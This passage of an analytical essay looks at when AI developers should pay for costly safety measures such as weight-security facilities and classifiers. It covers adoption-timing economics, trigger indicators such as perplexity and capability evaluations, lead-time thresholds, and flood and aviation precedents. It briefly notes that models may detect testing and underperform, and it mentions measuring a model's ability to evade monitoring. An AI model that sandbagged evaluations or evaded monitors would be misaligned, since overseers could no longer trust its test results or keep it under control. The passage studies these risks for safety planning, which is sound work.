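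For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, these overheads would be $237 million and about $9 million. If the classifiers prevented $50 million of harm a year, they would not have been worth their cost in January 2025 but clearly would have been in January 2026. If they prevented $300 million a year, the developer should have switched them on at the start, even if it had foreseen the whole price fall, as long as they did not make the models too much less useful. If the same 27-fold fall had applied to a one-off purchase, the developer should have waited under the rule unless a single year's benefit was more than three times the price.

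Other measures can be sorted in the same way without a good forecast of their cost. Automated alignment audits, in which one AI model searches another for signs of deception or other bad behaviour, have mostly running costs. The developer pays for each audit separately and can buy a cheaper one next time, so it should start auditing as soon as an audit is worth its current price.

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, is closer to the isolated facility. Most of the cost comes from writing the proof, and each change to the code adds more. If a developer expects the price of proofs to halve every year, it should verify its existing code only where a proof would prevent harm worth at least about 79% of the proof's price each year. The code that guards model weights might meet that standard even if most other code doesn't.

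### Why sensible buyers look slow

Economists took up this subject because firms seemed to adopt good technology too slowly. Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that expectations of future improvement were a neglected part of the explanation. He wrote in *On technological expectations* (1983) that a firm's behavior may look irrational if one assumes the technology won't improve further, but often makes sense given what the firm expected.

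Steel is a standard example of slow adoption. According to Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, the basic oxygen furnace dates from 1949, but no major American steelmaker adopted it until 1964. It accounted for 12.2% of American capacity in 1968 and 80% by 1980. Hoppe notes one possible explanation from the economist Ulrich Doraszelski, that firms wait until a new technology has matured.

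American tractors are an even better example, because their price fell long before most farmers bought one. According to Stokey, tractors were on sale from 1910, and their quality-adjusted price fell most sharply before 1920, but few farmers bought one in those years. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) attribute much of the later rush to wages, which rose steeply from the mid-1930s. Higher wages raised b by making a labour-saving machine worth more, long after K had fallen.

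In *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, Weiss (1994) tested Rosenberg's idea on makers of printed circuit boards that were deciding whether to switch to a new way of mounting components. According to Hoppe's summary, uncertainty about further progress discouraged firms from buying the current version. Firms with more skill and knowledge were also less inclined to adopt early, perhaps because they could learn more by waiting.

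The formal models mostly agree once an error in one of them is corrected. *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption* (Farzin, Huisman and Kort, 1998) studied a firm that makes an irreversible choice while better technologies arrive at unpredictable times and bring improvements of unpredictable size. It concluded that a firm able to switch only a limited number of times should follow the ordinary break-even test. *Investment in Technological Innovations under Rivalry and Uncertainty* (Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos, 2015) reports that Doraszelski found and corrected an error in this work in 2001. In the corrected model, the firm waits longer than the break-even test implies.

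How long a buyer should wait also depends on whether it can buy again. *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality* (Smith and Ulu, 2012) compares a buyer who ignores the option of waiting, a buyer who can buy once at any time, and a buyer who can upgrade repeatedly. The first follows the break-even test, which the paper calls "naive". The second may turn down even a technology that would pay for itself in the first period, because buying it rules out a better one later. The third should always accept such a technology, since it can collect the first period's gain and still replace the technology later. Many software safeguards can be upgraded in this way. If a developer has to rebuild a safeguard for every new generation of models anyway, it should build today's version whenever doing so will pay for itself before the next generation arrives.

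To judge whether a developer adopted a measure too late, one would have to know what price it expected at the time. Others can check this if the developer wrote its price forecast into the trigger.

### When the price falls only if somebody buys

The price of a technology often falls because somebody pays for the early, expensive version and learns how to make a better one, which economists call learning by doing. Stokey models this by letting the fixed cost of adoption fall as more producers adopt. The largest producers go first because they have the most to gain, and their experience makes adoption cheap enough for the next largest. But the process starts only if the largest producer is willing to pay the full price with no one to learn from.

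Suppose two AI companies could each build an isolated facility that would prevent $12 million of harm a year, which makes it worth $120 million to each company. The first to build pays $100 million, for a gain of $20 million. Its contractors learn from their mistakes, so a company that builds a year later pays $60 million and gains $60 million, or $54.3 million in today's money. Each company does better by waiting a year if it thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the other will build now. If both wait, the contractors learn nothing and the price stays at $100 million.

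Hoppe describes a similar contest in a 1992 model by Mariotti, where the first adopter reveals to everyone else whether the technology is any good. Each firm would rather another went first, and in the equilibrium Mariotti studies, there is some chance that nobody ever adopts. The first adopter gives the others information instead of a lower price, but they have the same temptation to wait.

Competition gives firms a reason to adopt ordinary technology sooner, even though waiting would lower the cost. In the models of Reinganum and of Fudenberg and Tirole, which Hoppe also surveys, adoption gets cheaper over time, but the first firm to adopt takes business from its rival. When firms cannot commit to a date, each tries to adopt just before the other, so the first adoption comes earlier than the leader would otherwise have chosen. A safety measure may win over some security-minded customers,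 but it mostly protects people who buy nothing from the company, so companies have much less reason to race to adopt it.

The two companies could fix their problem with a contract. If the second company paid $20 million towards the first company's facility, the first would gain $40 million and the second $34.3 million, and both would do better than if they built separately today. Publishing the design would spread the savings but wouldn't reward the first company for going first. A government could also buy the first facility.

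A company can learn from its own early use of a measure, which is a reason to start early. *Investment in technological innovations* (Grenadier and Weiss, 1997) models firms that become better able to benefit from future innovations by adopting a current one. If a measure gets cheaper only through the developer's own use, waiting won't lower its cost, and a facility slightly below break-even may be worth building for the experience. The classifiers seem to have benefited from both technical progress and experience. A newer underlying model, with the engineering improvements that came with it, cut the cost of the more accurate classifier by two-thirds. Designing the exchange classifier depended on knowing how attackers had beaten the previous system.

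Protecting model weights against governments is the hardest case. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale of security levels for model weights, the highest of which, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic says it put its own third-level safeguards, which are aimed at much weaker attackers, in place at "reasonable costs", but it gives no figure.

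A measure that nobody can build has no price, so there is no g to forecast. A company cannot wait for SL5 to get cheaper as it can for a computer, because somebody must first do the research, and most of the benefit may go to companies that did not pay for it. To comply with a trigger that requires SL5 by a certain date, a company must either finance that research well beforehand or stop building models that need the protection. In February 2026 Anthropic listed "moonshot R&D" projects on unprecedented levels of security among its goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments.

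### Pilots

Research and small trials are an alternative to buying or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company deciding whether to install an AI system while the technology improves quickly. If it installs now, it earns money immediately but benefits from only part of the later improvement. If it waits, it keeps its options open but learns nothing about its own needs. A pilot earns nothing at first but makes the company more skilled at using whatever it installs later.

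In one of Tewari's examples, the company expects the technology to improve by 80%, and a system installed today would capture a fifth of that improvement. On a scale where full installation costs 2, installing now loses 0.098, waiting gains 0.014 and a pilot gains 0.117. If the installed system captured four-fifths of the improvement, installing now would be the best choice and would gain 0.358. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay the full system and start the pilot.

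Tewari works at an investment firm and chose the numbers to illustrate the theory, so they don't show how large these gains are in practice. The condition for running a pilot is more useful. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns adds more to the value of the later decision than the pilot costs. An impressive demonstration doesn't meet this condition if its lessons no longer apply to the next model.

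The model fits safety measures imperfectly. Tewari's company only forgoes income during the pilot, while a developer that pilots a safeguard remains exposed to the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. Partial protection may also be worth very little. A thief will steal the copy of the weights outside the trial facility, and a filter on one account in a hundred will not stop anyone who can open a second account. What the developer learns from the pilot therefore has to justify the expense.

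The value of an early pilot depends heavily on how fast the danger grows. Suppose a pilot would cut the price of the isolated facility by a quarter at every later date. With harm constant at $10 million a year and the price falling at 40% a year, the company would build after 3.3 years instead of 4.0, and the pilot would be worth $4.0 million today. If harm instead grew at 60% a year, the company would build after 1.3 years instead of 1.6, and the pilot would be worth $12.0 million. A company waiting for a lower price on protection against a fast-growing threat should probably run a pilot in the meantime.

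Before relying on the final system, Cunningham and colleagues piloted it in "shadow deployment", where the classifiers judged real traffic without acting on it. This let them measure the 0.05% figure without subjecting customers to wrongful refusals. They could not learn from ordinary traffic whether the system would withstand a determined attacker, so they also had people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to break it. A pilot of a security facility would need similar attack testing.

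A company can also settle for a pilot instead of full deployment. Tewari asks companies to name one observable condition for moving to full deployment and another for ending the pilot. For a safety measure, the condition for full deployment is a trigger, and the developer should write it down before the pilot begins, along with the price at which it expects to adopt the measure.

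## What should the trigger measure, and how early must it fire?

A company can get a new quote for its isolated facility at any time, but it can't measure expected harm directly. It has to track a proxy that correlates with the danger, and every candidate proxy misses some of that danger. The company also has to set the threshold low enough to leave time to build the facility. At the speed AI improved in 2026, that can mean acting when the proxy is at a small fraction of the dangerous level.

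### What each indicator catches

| Indicator | Catches | Misses | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the measure | Protection becoming affordable | Any change in the danger | Independently of the danger |
| Training compute | Unusually large training runs | Gains from better methods | Before training starts |
| Capability evaluations | What a model can do in a test | Who will use it, and abilities the testers failed to draw out | Usually before release |
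| Rate of progress | A general speed-up | Which danger is growing | After the speed-up |
| Incidents | Real attempts and real damage | Unreported events and first-time disasters | After the danger |
| Expected harm | Everything, in principle | Whatever the estimate gets wrong | With its inputs |

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the earliest measure available because a developer plans it in advance. Koessler and colleagues consider it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The European Union's AI Act sets such a filter at 10^25 operations. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed filter lets increasingly capable models through. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude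 models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. A filter at 10^26 would have missed most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier.

Capability evaluations measure dangerous abilities more directly, but their scores depend heavily on how testers run them. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, models did up to 59% better on it when testers let them produce 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 10 million, with no sign of a plateau. On the full version of CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks built on real software flaws, the best models solved about 20%, while OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own test setup. A trigger set at 50% on CyberGym could therefore have fired or not for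 the same model, depending on which tasks were included and how the test was run.

Counting incidents requires no theory about what a model can do, but incidents are a lagging indicator and people report only some of them. Americans reported $16.6 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2024, while *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the whole world. The two figures cover different populations, but reported losses are clearly a small part of the total. Incident counts are nearly useless for rare disasters. A catastrophe with a 5% chance of happening each year has a 60% chance of not happening in ten years, and the first recorded incident may be the loss the measure was meant to prevent. Failed attempts are more frequent, which is why the facility's trigger counts attempted thefts instead of completed ones.

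Measuring the rate of progress can reveal a speed-up before anyone knows what its effects will be. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* measures this rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and proposes a trigger at five times the historical rate, sustained for three months. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, a gain of 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. Earlier Claude models had gained 16.4 points a year, so the new rate was about 2.7 times the old one and the trigger would not have fired.

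The answer depends on the baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, and the Claude baseline comes from the faster period after that. If the earlier rate had been slower by the same factor, the ratio against that rate would have been about 5, right at the threshold. This calculation is rough because Epoch AI and Anthropic use different benchmarks. The baseline also has to stay fixed, because a trend line refitted every year would rise with a steady acceleration, and the trigger might never fire. The reading always comes late, because a model can't be scored until it exists, and by then its developer may already be using it to build the next one. Developers' thresholds for AI-accelerated research have the same weakness when they rely on observed progress alone.

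### Attempts, success and damage

In theory, expected harm is the right thing to watch, because it is the quantity in the break-even test. Koessler and colleagues would nevertheless base decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk estimates to help set them, since the estimates are unreliable and a company has a motive to make them low. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to do this in a way that outsiders can check. For each type of attack,

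expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × damage per success

The harm attributable to AI is this figure with the model available minus the figure without it, added up over all types of attack.

For account phishing, the paper assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which one in ten succeeds and does $10,000 of damage, for a total of $80 billion a year. If a hypothetical model increased the attempts by 10% and the success rate from 10% to 11%, the annual harm would rise to $96.8 billion, an increase of $16.8 billion. Increases that look small in a test report can therefore add billions of dollars of harm when the baseline is large.

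The paper repeats this for ten types of attack and finds that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it. It then multiplies this figure by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access and lower when the developer restricts who can use the model. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

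These figures are illustrative. Most of the inputs are the paper's own choices, and the ten types of attack are fitted to a $500 billion total that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. About 73% of the added harm comes from unskilled attackers, and the calculation gives no credit for defenders who use AI against them. But even if defenders prevented all of that harm and the world total were at the bottom of its range, the model would still add about $3.7 billion a year. So the conclusion that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion is fairly robust to those two doubts, but the $67.9 billion estimate is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

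The paper's lowest cyber trigger fires when a model completes the whole 32-step attack at least some of the time within 100 million tokens. The paper does not use the dollar figure to set this trigger.

| Model | Date | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
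| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

To guard against flukes, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. With the type of interval it names, a single success meets this requirement however many attempts the model makes, so the requirement adds no protection. The number of attempts matters much more. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. Testers would need 59 attempts to bring its chance of failing every time below 5%.

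For biological weapons, the paper gives no figure because nobody can observe any of the three quantities. There have been almost no sophisticated attacks in modern times, so the number of attempts is close to zero, the success rate is unknown and the damage is hypothetical. An estimate of phishing losses can eventually be checked against victim surveys, but there is no comparable data for catching a bad estimate of biological risk.

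Experts could estimate an attacker's chance of success at each stage, from choosing an agent to releasing it, and multiply the results. Suppose the chance is 50% for planning and 5% for each of two laboratory stages. The overall chance is then 0.125%. A model that made the planning perfect would raise it only to 0.25%, while one that raised both laboratory stages to 50% would raise it to 12.5%. This method can understate the risk if it counts only one way through a stage. If there are two independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the attacker's chance of getting through is almost 10%.

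Existing tests mostly cover planning and knowledge, where the models already do well, and provide little evidence about the laboratory stages that hold an attacker back. Anthropic has come closest to testing the whole chain, with trials that compare the plans people write with and without a model's help. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without, and participants with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just under a warning level of 2. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and came without error margins, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Other companies also cannot repeat the trials. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that a biological trigger will first need expert estimates for the laboratory stages, made by a method all the companies share.

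### False alarms and misses

The trigger for the isolated facility fires on the second serious attempt to steal model weights within twelve months. If attempts happen at random and average one a year, which only just justifies the facility, the trigger will still fire in 26% of years. If they average two a year, it will fail to fire in 41% of years. Waiting for a third attempt would reduce the false alarms to 8% of years but increase the misses to 68%. Without better information, no threshold would reduce both, so the company has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid a miss.

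Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this, known as the cost-loss rule. Protection costs C, and without it there is a probability p of losing L. The expected loss is p × L, so protection is worth buying when

p > C / L

A $100 million measure that would prevent a $2 billion loss is worth taking once the probability of the loss exceeds 5%. If the measure would prevent only half the loss, the probability has to exceed 10%. If it would prevent the whole loss but cost only $40 million, the probability has to exceed just 2%. The company should therefore require less evidence of danger as the measure's price falls.

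A false alarm costs the company $100 million, and a miss costs it $1.9 billion more than acting would have. The company should therefore tolerate up to 19 false alarms to avoid one miss, far more than most people would expect of a well-run alarm.

Suppose the company has a test for a dangerous ability and can choose among three thresholds. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. The last two columns show the expected cost of following the test, including the cost of the measure and the losses from dangerous models the test misses.

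| Threshold | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Cost if 4% of models are dangerous | Cost if 20% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | $43 million | $211 million |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | $29 million | $104 million |
| Low | 95% | 30% | $37 million | $63 million |
| No test, never adopt | – | – | $80 million | $400 million |
| No test, always adopt | – | – | $100 million | $100 million |

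If 4% of models are dangerous, the middle threshold is best. Only a quarter of the models it flags will be dangerous, but that is enough to justify acting on every alarm. If 20% are dangerous, the low threshold is best. Relying on the middle one would then be worse than having no test, because the company would skip the measure for models that pass, and those models still have a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, which is enough to justify the measure. The company should therefore lower its threshold as models become more likely to be dangerous, even if the test hasn't changed.

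As in the break-even test, the loss has to include harm to outsiders. A company that counted only its own share, a tenth of the $2 billion, wouldn't buy the measure until the probability reached 50%.

### When tests cannot settle the question

Anthropic found its capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended.

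In unclear cases, Anthropic adopted the safeguards as a precaution, but it says its uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. The cost-loss rule helps explain the difference. A 10% chance of danger is more than enough to justify a cheap filter on one company's models, but it may not justify an industry-wide halt that costs a hundred times as much.

A trigger should therefore cover cases where the evidence is unclear. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a model policy for companies to adapt, requires the safeguards unless the developer has reasonably strong evidence that its model lacks the dangerous ability. A company using this rule cannot put off a measure by running weak tests. However, the rule causes more false alarms, and it will fire for every new model once the tests become too easy to show that a model lacks the ability.

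Tests quickly become too easy. *Understanding AI* gives a typical example in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. Such a test distinguishes between models only in the middle of its range. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rejected Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, as a cyber indicator because models had already reached about 93% on it.

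A test can also stop being useful as a trigger before models reach its maximum score. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models scored about 52% in spring 2026, while human experts averaged about 22%. A threshold at expert level had already fired for the leading models, so it couldn't be used to detect further gains. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a low score may mean that a model performed below its ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* mentions this as a possible reason for Opus 4.6's weaker result.

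One remedy is to specify in the trigger when a harder test must replace the current one, for example before the best score passes 70%. Another is to measure how AI performs in real work instead of on tests. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking the automation of AI research by the share of code AI agents write, the length of the tasks they can complete and how helpful technical staff find them. The share of code also has a ceiling, because it cannot exceed 100%.

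### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as an indicator that doesn't need a separate test for each danger. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 typically gives the right token a probability of 37%, and one at 0.76 gives it 47%.

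In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's perplexity figures and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. A summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

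*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal for the trigger. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman repeated the call for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

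A developer can measure perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before turning the model into a product. Perplexity also reflects efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses, which is why a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) thinks it is a much better measure than compute. But it doesn't indicate what a model will be able to do. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

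Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve and praised perplexity as a research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese report, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), gives the details.

The first drawback is that perplexity doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a better perplexity than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to make perplexity look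 worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost. His third is that companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's own graph supports the first objection. According to thezvi, it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, even though OpenAI made progress in that period, almost entirely through later training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap would still allow. Among reasoning models with published weights, progress at a fixed perplexity was about half as fast as the overall progress of the best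 models, with a plausible range from 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

The score also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. If one company's model divides a passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.76, a second company's model that predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 130 tokens will score 0.58, and would seem to have crossed the limit long ago. Measuring the score per character instead of per token would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to agree on which text to test.

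Kaplan would add measures of a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements, so their positions are closer than the objections make them seem. Perplexity seems useful as an early warning that prompts a company to rerun its other tests. It would be a poor sole trigger for an expensive measure, mainly because a company could easily avoid setting it off.

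### How low to set the threshold

Whatever the indicator, the safety measure has to be working before the danger arrives. In November 2026 METR reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a safety measure takes 12 months to build, task length will double 12 / 3.6 = 3.3 times before it is ready, growing by a factor of 2^3.3, or about 10. The company must therefore start building when task length is about a tenth of the dangerous level.

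This assumes that the company notices at once. If it tests every three months, the indicator may pass the threshold the day after a test, and the company won't find out for another three months. It then needs 15 months of warning, during which the indicator grows eighteenfold. For an indicator that doubles every d months, a lead time of n months and m months between tests, the rule is

threshold = dangerous level / 2^((n + m) / d)

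If tasks of 100 hours were dangerous, the trigger would have to fire at about 5.6 hours.

| Lead time | Threshold with constant monitoring | Threshold with a test every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1/1.8 of the dangerous level | 1/3.2 |
| 6 months | 1/3.2 | 1/5.7 |
| 12 months | 1/10 | 1/18 |
| 24 months | 1/102 | 1/181 |

Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. If the indicator doubles every 3.6 months, the trigger for such a practice has to fire at less than a hundredth of the dangerous level. The indicator may not register at a level that low, and a company that expects the danger within a few years would have to start preparing now.

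Lead time includes the time spent on paperwork. The sample trigger for the isolated facility gives the company 30 days to place the order and a year to open the building. Testing every three months can add another three months of delay, for a total of up to 16 months. Counting the 30 days lowers the threshold from 1/18 to 1/22.

The growth rate may also change after the company has set its threshold. Suppose it sets the threshold at an eighteenth of the dangerous level, and the doubling time then shortens from 3.6 months to 3. Capability would reach the dangerous level 12.5 months after crossing the threshold, and in the worst case the company would lose three of those months waiting for the next test. The facility would then open two and a half months too late, even though everybody met the deadline in the trigger. Uncertainty about the dangerous level has a larger effect. If the true level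 is a third of the company's estimate, the danger comes 5.7 months earlier, even at the original doubling time. If an agreement between developers slowed progress to a doubling every 7.2 months, the threshold could be set at about a quarter of the dangerous level and still leave enough time.

Some indicators, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rise by a roughly constant number of points a year. For these, the company should set the threshold by subtracting the expected rise from the dangerous score instead of dividing. To get 15 months of warning at the older rate of 16.4 points a year, it must set the threshold 20 points below the dangerous score. At the rate between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, it must set the threshold 54 points below.

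Other indicators hardly move until it is too late to respond. In the British cyber test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed the full attack in none of its attempts in February 2026, and Mythos Preview did so in 60% of attempts two months later. A company that waited for the first complete attack would have had no time to build anything. The average number of steps completed rose more gradually, and a trigger set at 11 of the 32 steps would have fired more than four months before the first complete attacks. A safety measure that takes a long time to build needs an intermediate result like this as its indicator, even if the final result is a better sign of danger.

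### Buffers and decision points

AI developers have allowed for some of this with safety buffers of the kind Karnofsky describes. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, with a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. A model that passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level.

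The sixfold buffer covers the gap between tests but leaves little time to build the facility. In an example that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes from a later Anthropic policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months and a sixfold increase takes 9.8 months, so in the worst case Anthropic would have 2.2 months between the alarm and the danger, or 1.1 months if progress were twice as fast. The facility takes a year to build, so Anthropic would have had to start it well before the alarm or keep its promise to pause.

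Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training on an existing model. A later version added an "alert threshold", which warns that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next tests. This buffer too covers the time between tests, but not the time needed to build a safety measure.

METR's template comes closer to a full lead-time rule. Under it, the developer repeats the main tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. The developer publishes "early warning thresholds", scores below which it is confident that a model is not dangerous, and a timeline for reaching each level of security. Staff also send the chief executive regular forecasts of when the models will cross the first thresholds. A company could compare these forecasts with its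 security timeline, and start the security work earlier if it would otherwise finish after the models cross those thresholds.

Planners who protect cities from flooding routinely make this comparison. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, describes a method that starts from the existing protection. Planners first identify the adaptation tipping point, which is the condition under which that protection would no longer be good enough, such as a certain rise in sea level. The same condition applies in every scenario, though the date it is reached varies. Planners then map the measures that could take over, including which ones would rule out others later. Finally, they choose signposts to monitor and the values at which work on the next measure has to begin, early enough for it to be ready at the tipping point.

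The British Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, works in a similar way. It covers London's flood defences until the end of the century and allows for a wide range of sea levels. The Agency monitors ten indicators, including average sea level, storm surge height, the condition of the defences and how often the Thames Barrier closes. If the sea rises faster than expected, the Agency makes its decisions earlier. A 2023 update brought the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Barrier forward by 15 years, to 2050. The Agency plans to decide by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the Barrier, so that the new system can be working by 2070.

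A lead time of 30 years is manageable because the sea rises slowly. At a steady 4 millimetres a year, it would rise only 12 of the 90 centimetres that the plan originally assumed by 2100. But an AI indicator that doubles every 3.6 months covers nine-tenths of the distance to the dangerous level in the year before it reaches that level. Unlike a tide gauge, an AI benchmark can also reach its maximum score, after which it can't register further progress.

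An AI company can still borrow the practice of splitting a measure into stages. Suppose the facility needs six months of design and permits, which cost $5 million, and then six months of construction, which cost $95 million. With a test every three months, the company should order the design when the indicator is at an eighteenth of the dangerous level, but it can wait to order construction until the indicator reaches about a sixth. If progress stalls between the two orders, the company has lost $5 million instead of $100 million. The facility still opens on the same date as it would have with a single order if progress continues. The company would have to recalculate both thresholds after every test, using the latest growth rate and builders' estimate.

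## Have other industries adopted costly safety measures on time?

London's flood planners have decades to prepare for a danger they can measure with a tide gauge, but few other industries have had these advantages. Fatal accidents prompted governments to require fuel-tank inerting and automatic train control, and nobody had written a trigger for either measure beforehand. American bank regulators and the World Bank had written triggers, but these often fired too late to do much good.

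### Aircraft fuel tanks

On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island and killed all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that vapour in the centre wing tank had ignited, but never established what ignited it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had always assumed that fuel tanks would contain flammable vapour and had concentrated on keeping sparks out. In December 1996 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't write the rules, recommended reducing the vapour hazard as well. One way to do this is inerting, which military aircraft had used for decades. It replaces much of the air above the fuel with nitrogen so that a spark can't set off an explosion.

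The FAA asked two panels of regulators and industry experts to study the idea. The first panel's report, the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (1998), estimated that onboard inerting would cost at least $20 billion over ten years. The FAA expected explosions to cost $2 billion over the same period, so even a perfect system would have cost at least ten times what it saved. About 70 experts on the second panel spent a year and more than 50,000 hours on the committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001), which found that the cheapest of its four main designs would cost 38.5 times its benefits. The panel also roughly estimated that nitrogen would suffocate 24 to 81 people, mostly workers, by 2020, while inerting would save 132 to 253 lives. It left the suffocation deaths out of its cost-benefit figures.

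Nobody seems to have stated beforehand what price would be low enough. The FAA came close to asking when it told the second panel to estimate, if it recommended none of the designs, what cost reduction or extra safety benefit would make inerting practical. In its conclusions, the panel listed research topics and called for components to become about ten times as reliable, but it named no price. It advised regulators to reconsider if somebody found a "practical means" of inerting whose benefits justified its cost. The panel's own figures imply that the cheapest design had to become 97% cheaper to break even, but no one turned that into a commitment.

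In March 2001, shortly before the second panel finished, a Thai Airways Boeing 737 exploded on the ground in Bangkok. FlightGlobal quotes the NTSB's acting chairman, Carol Carmody, as disappointed that the cost-benefit analysis had led the panel not to recommend inerting. The NTSB could object more easily because it didn't have to balance safety against cost.

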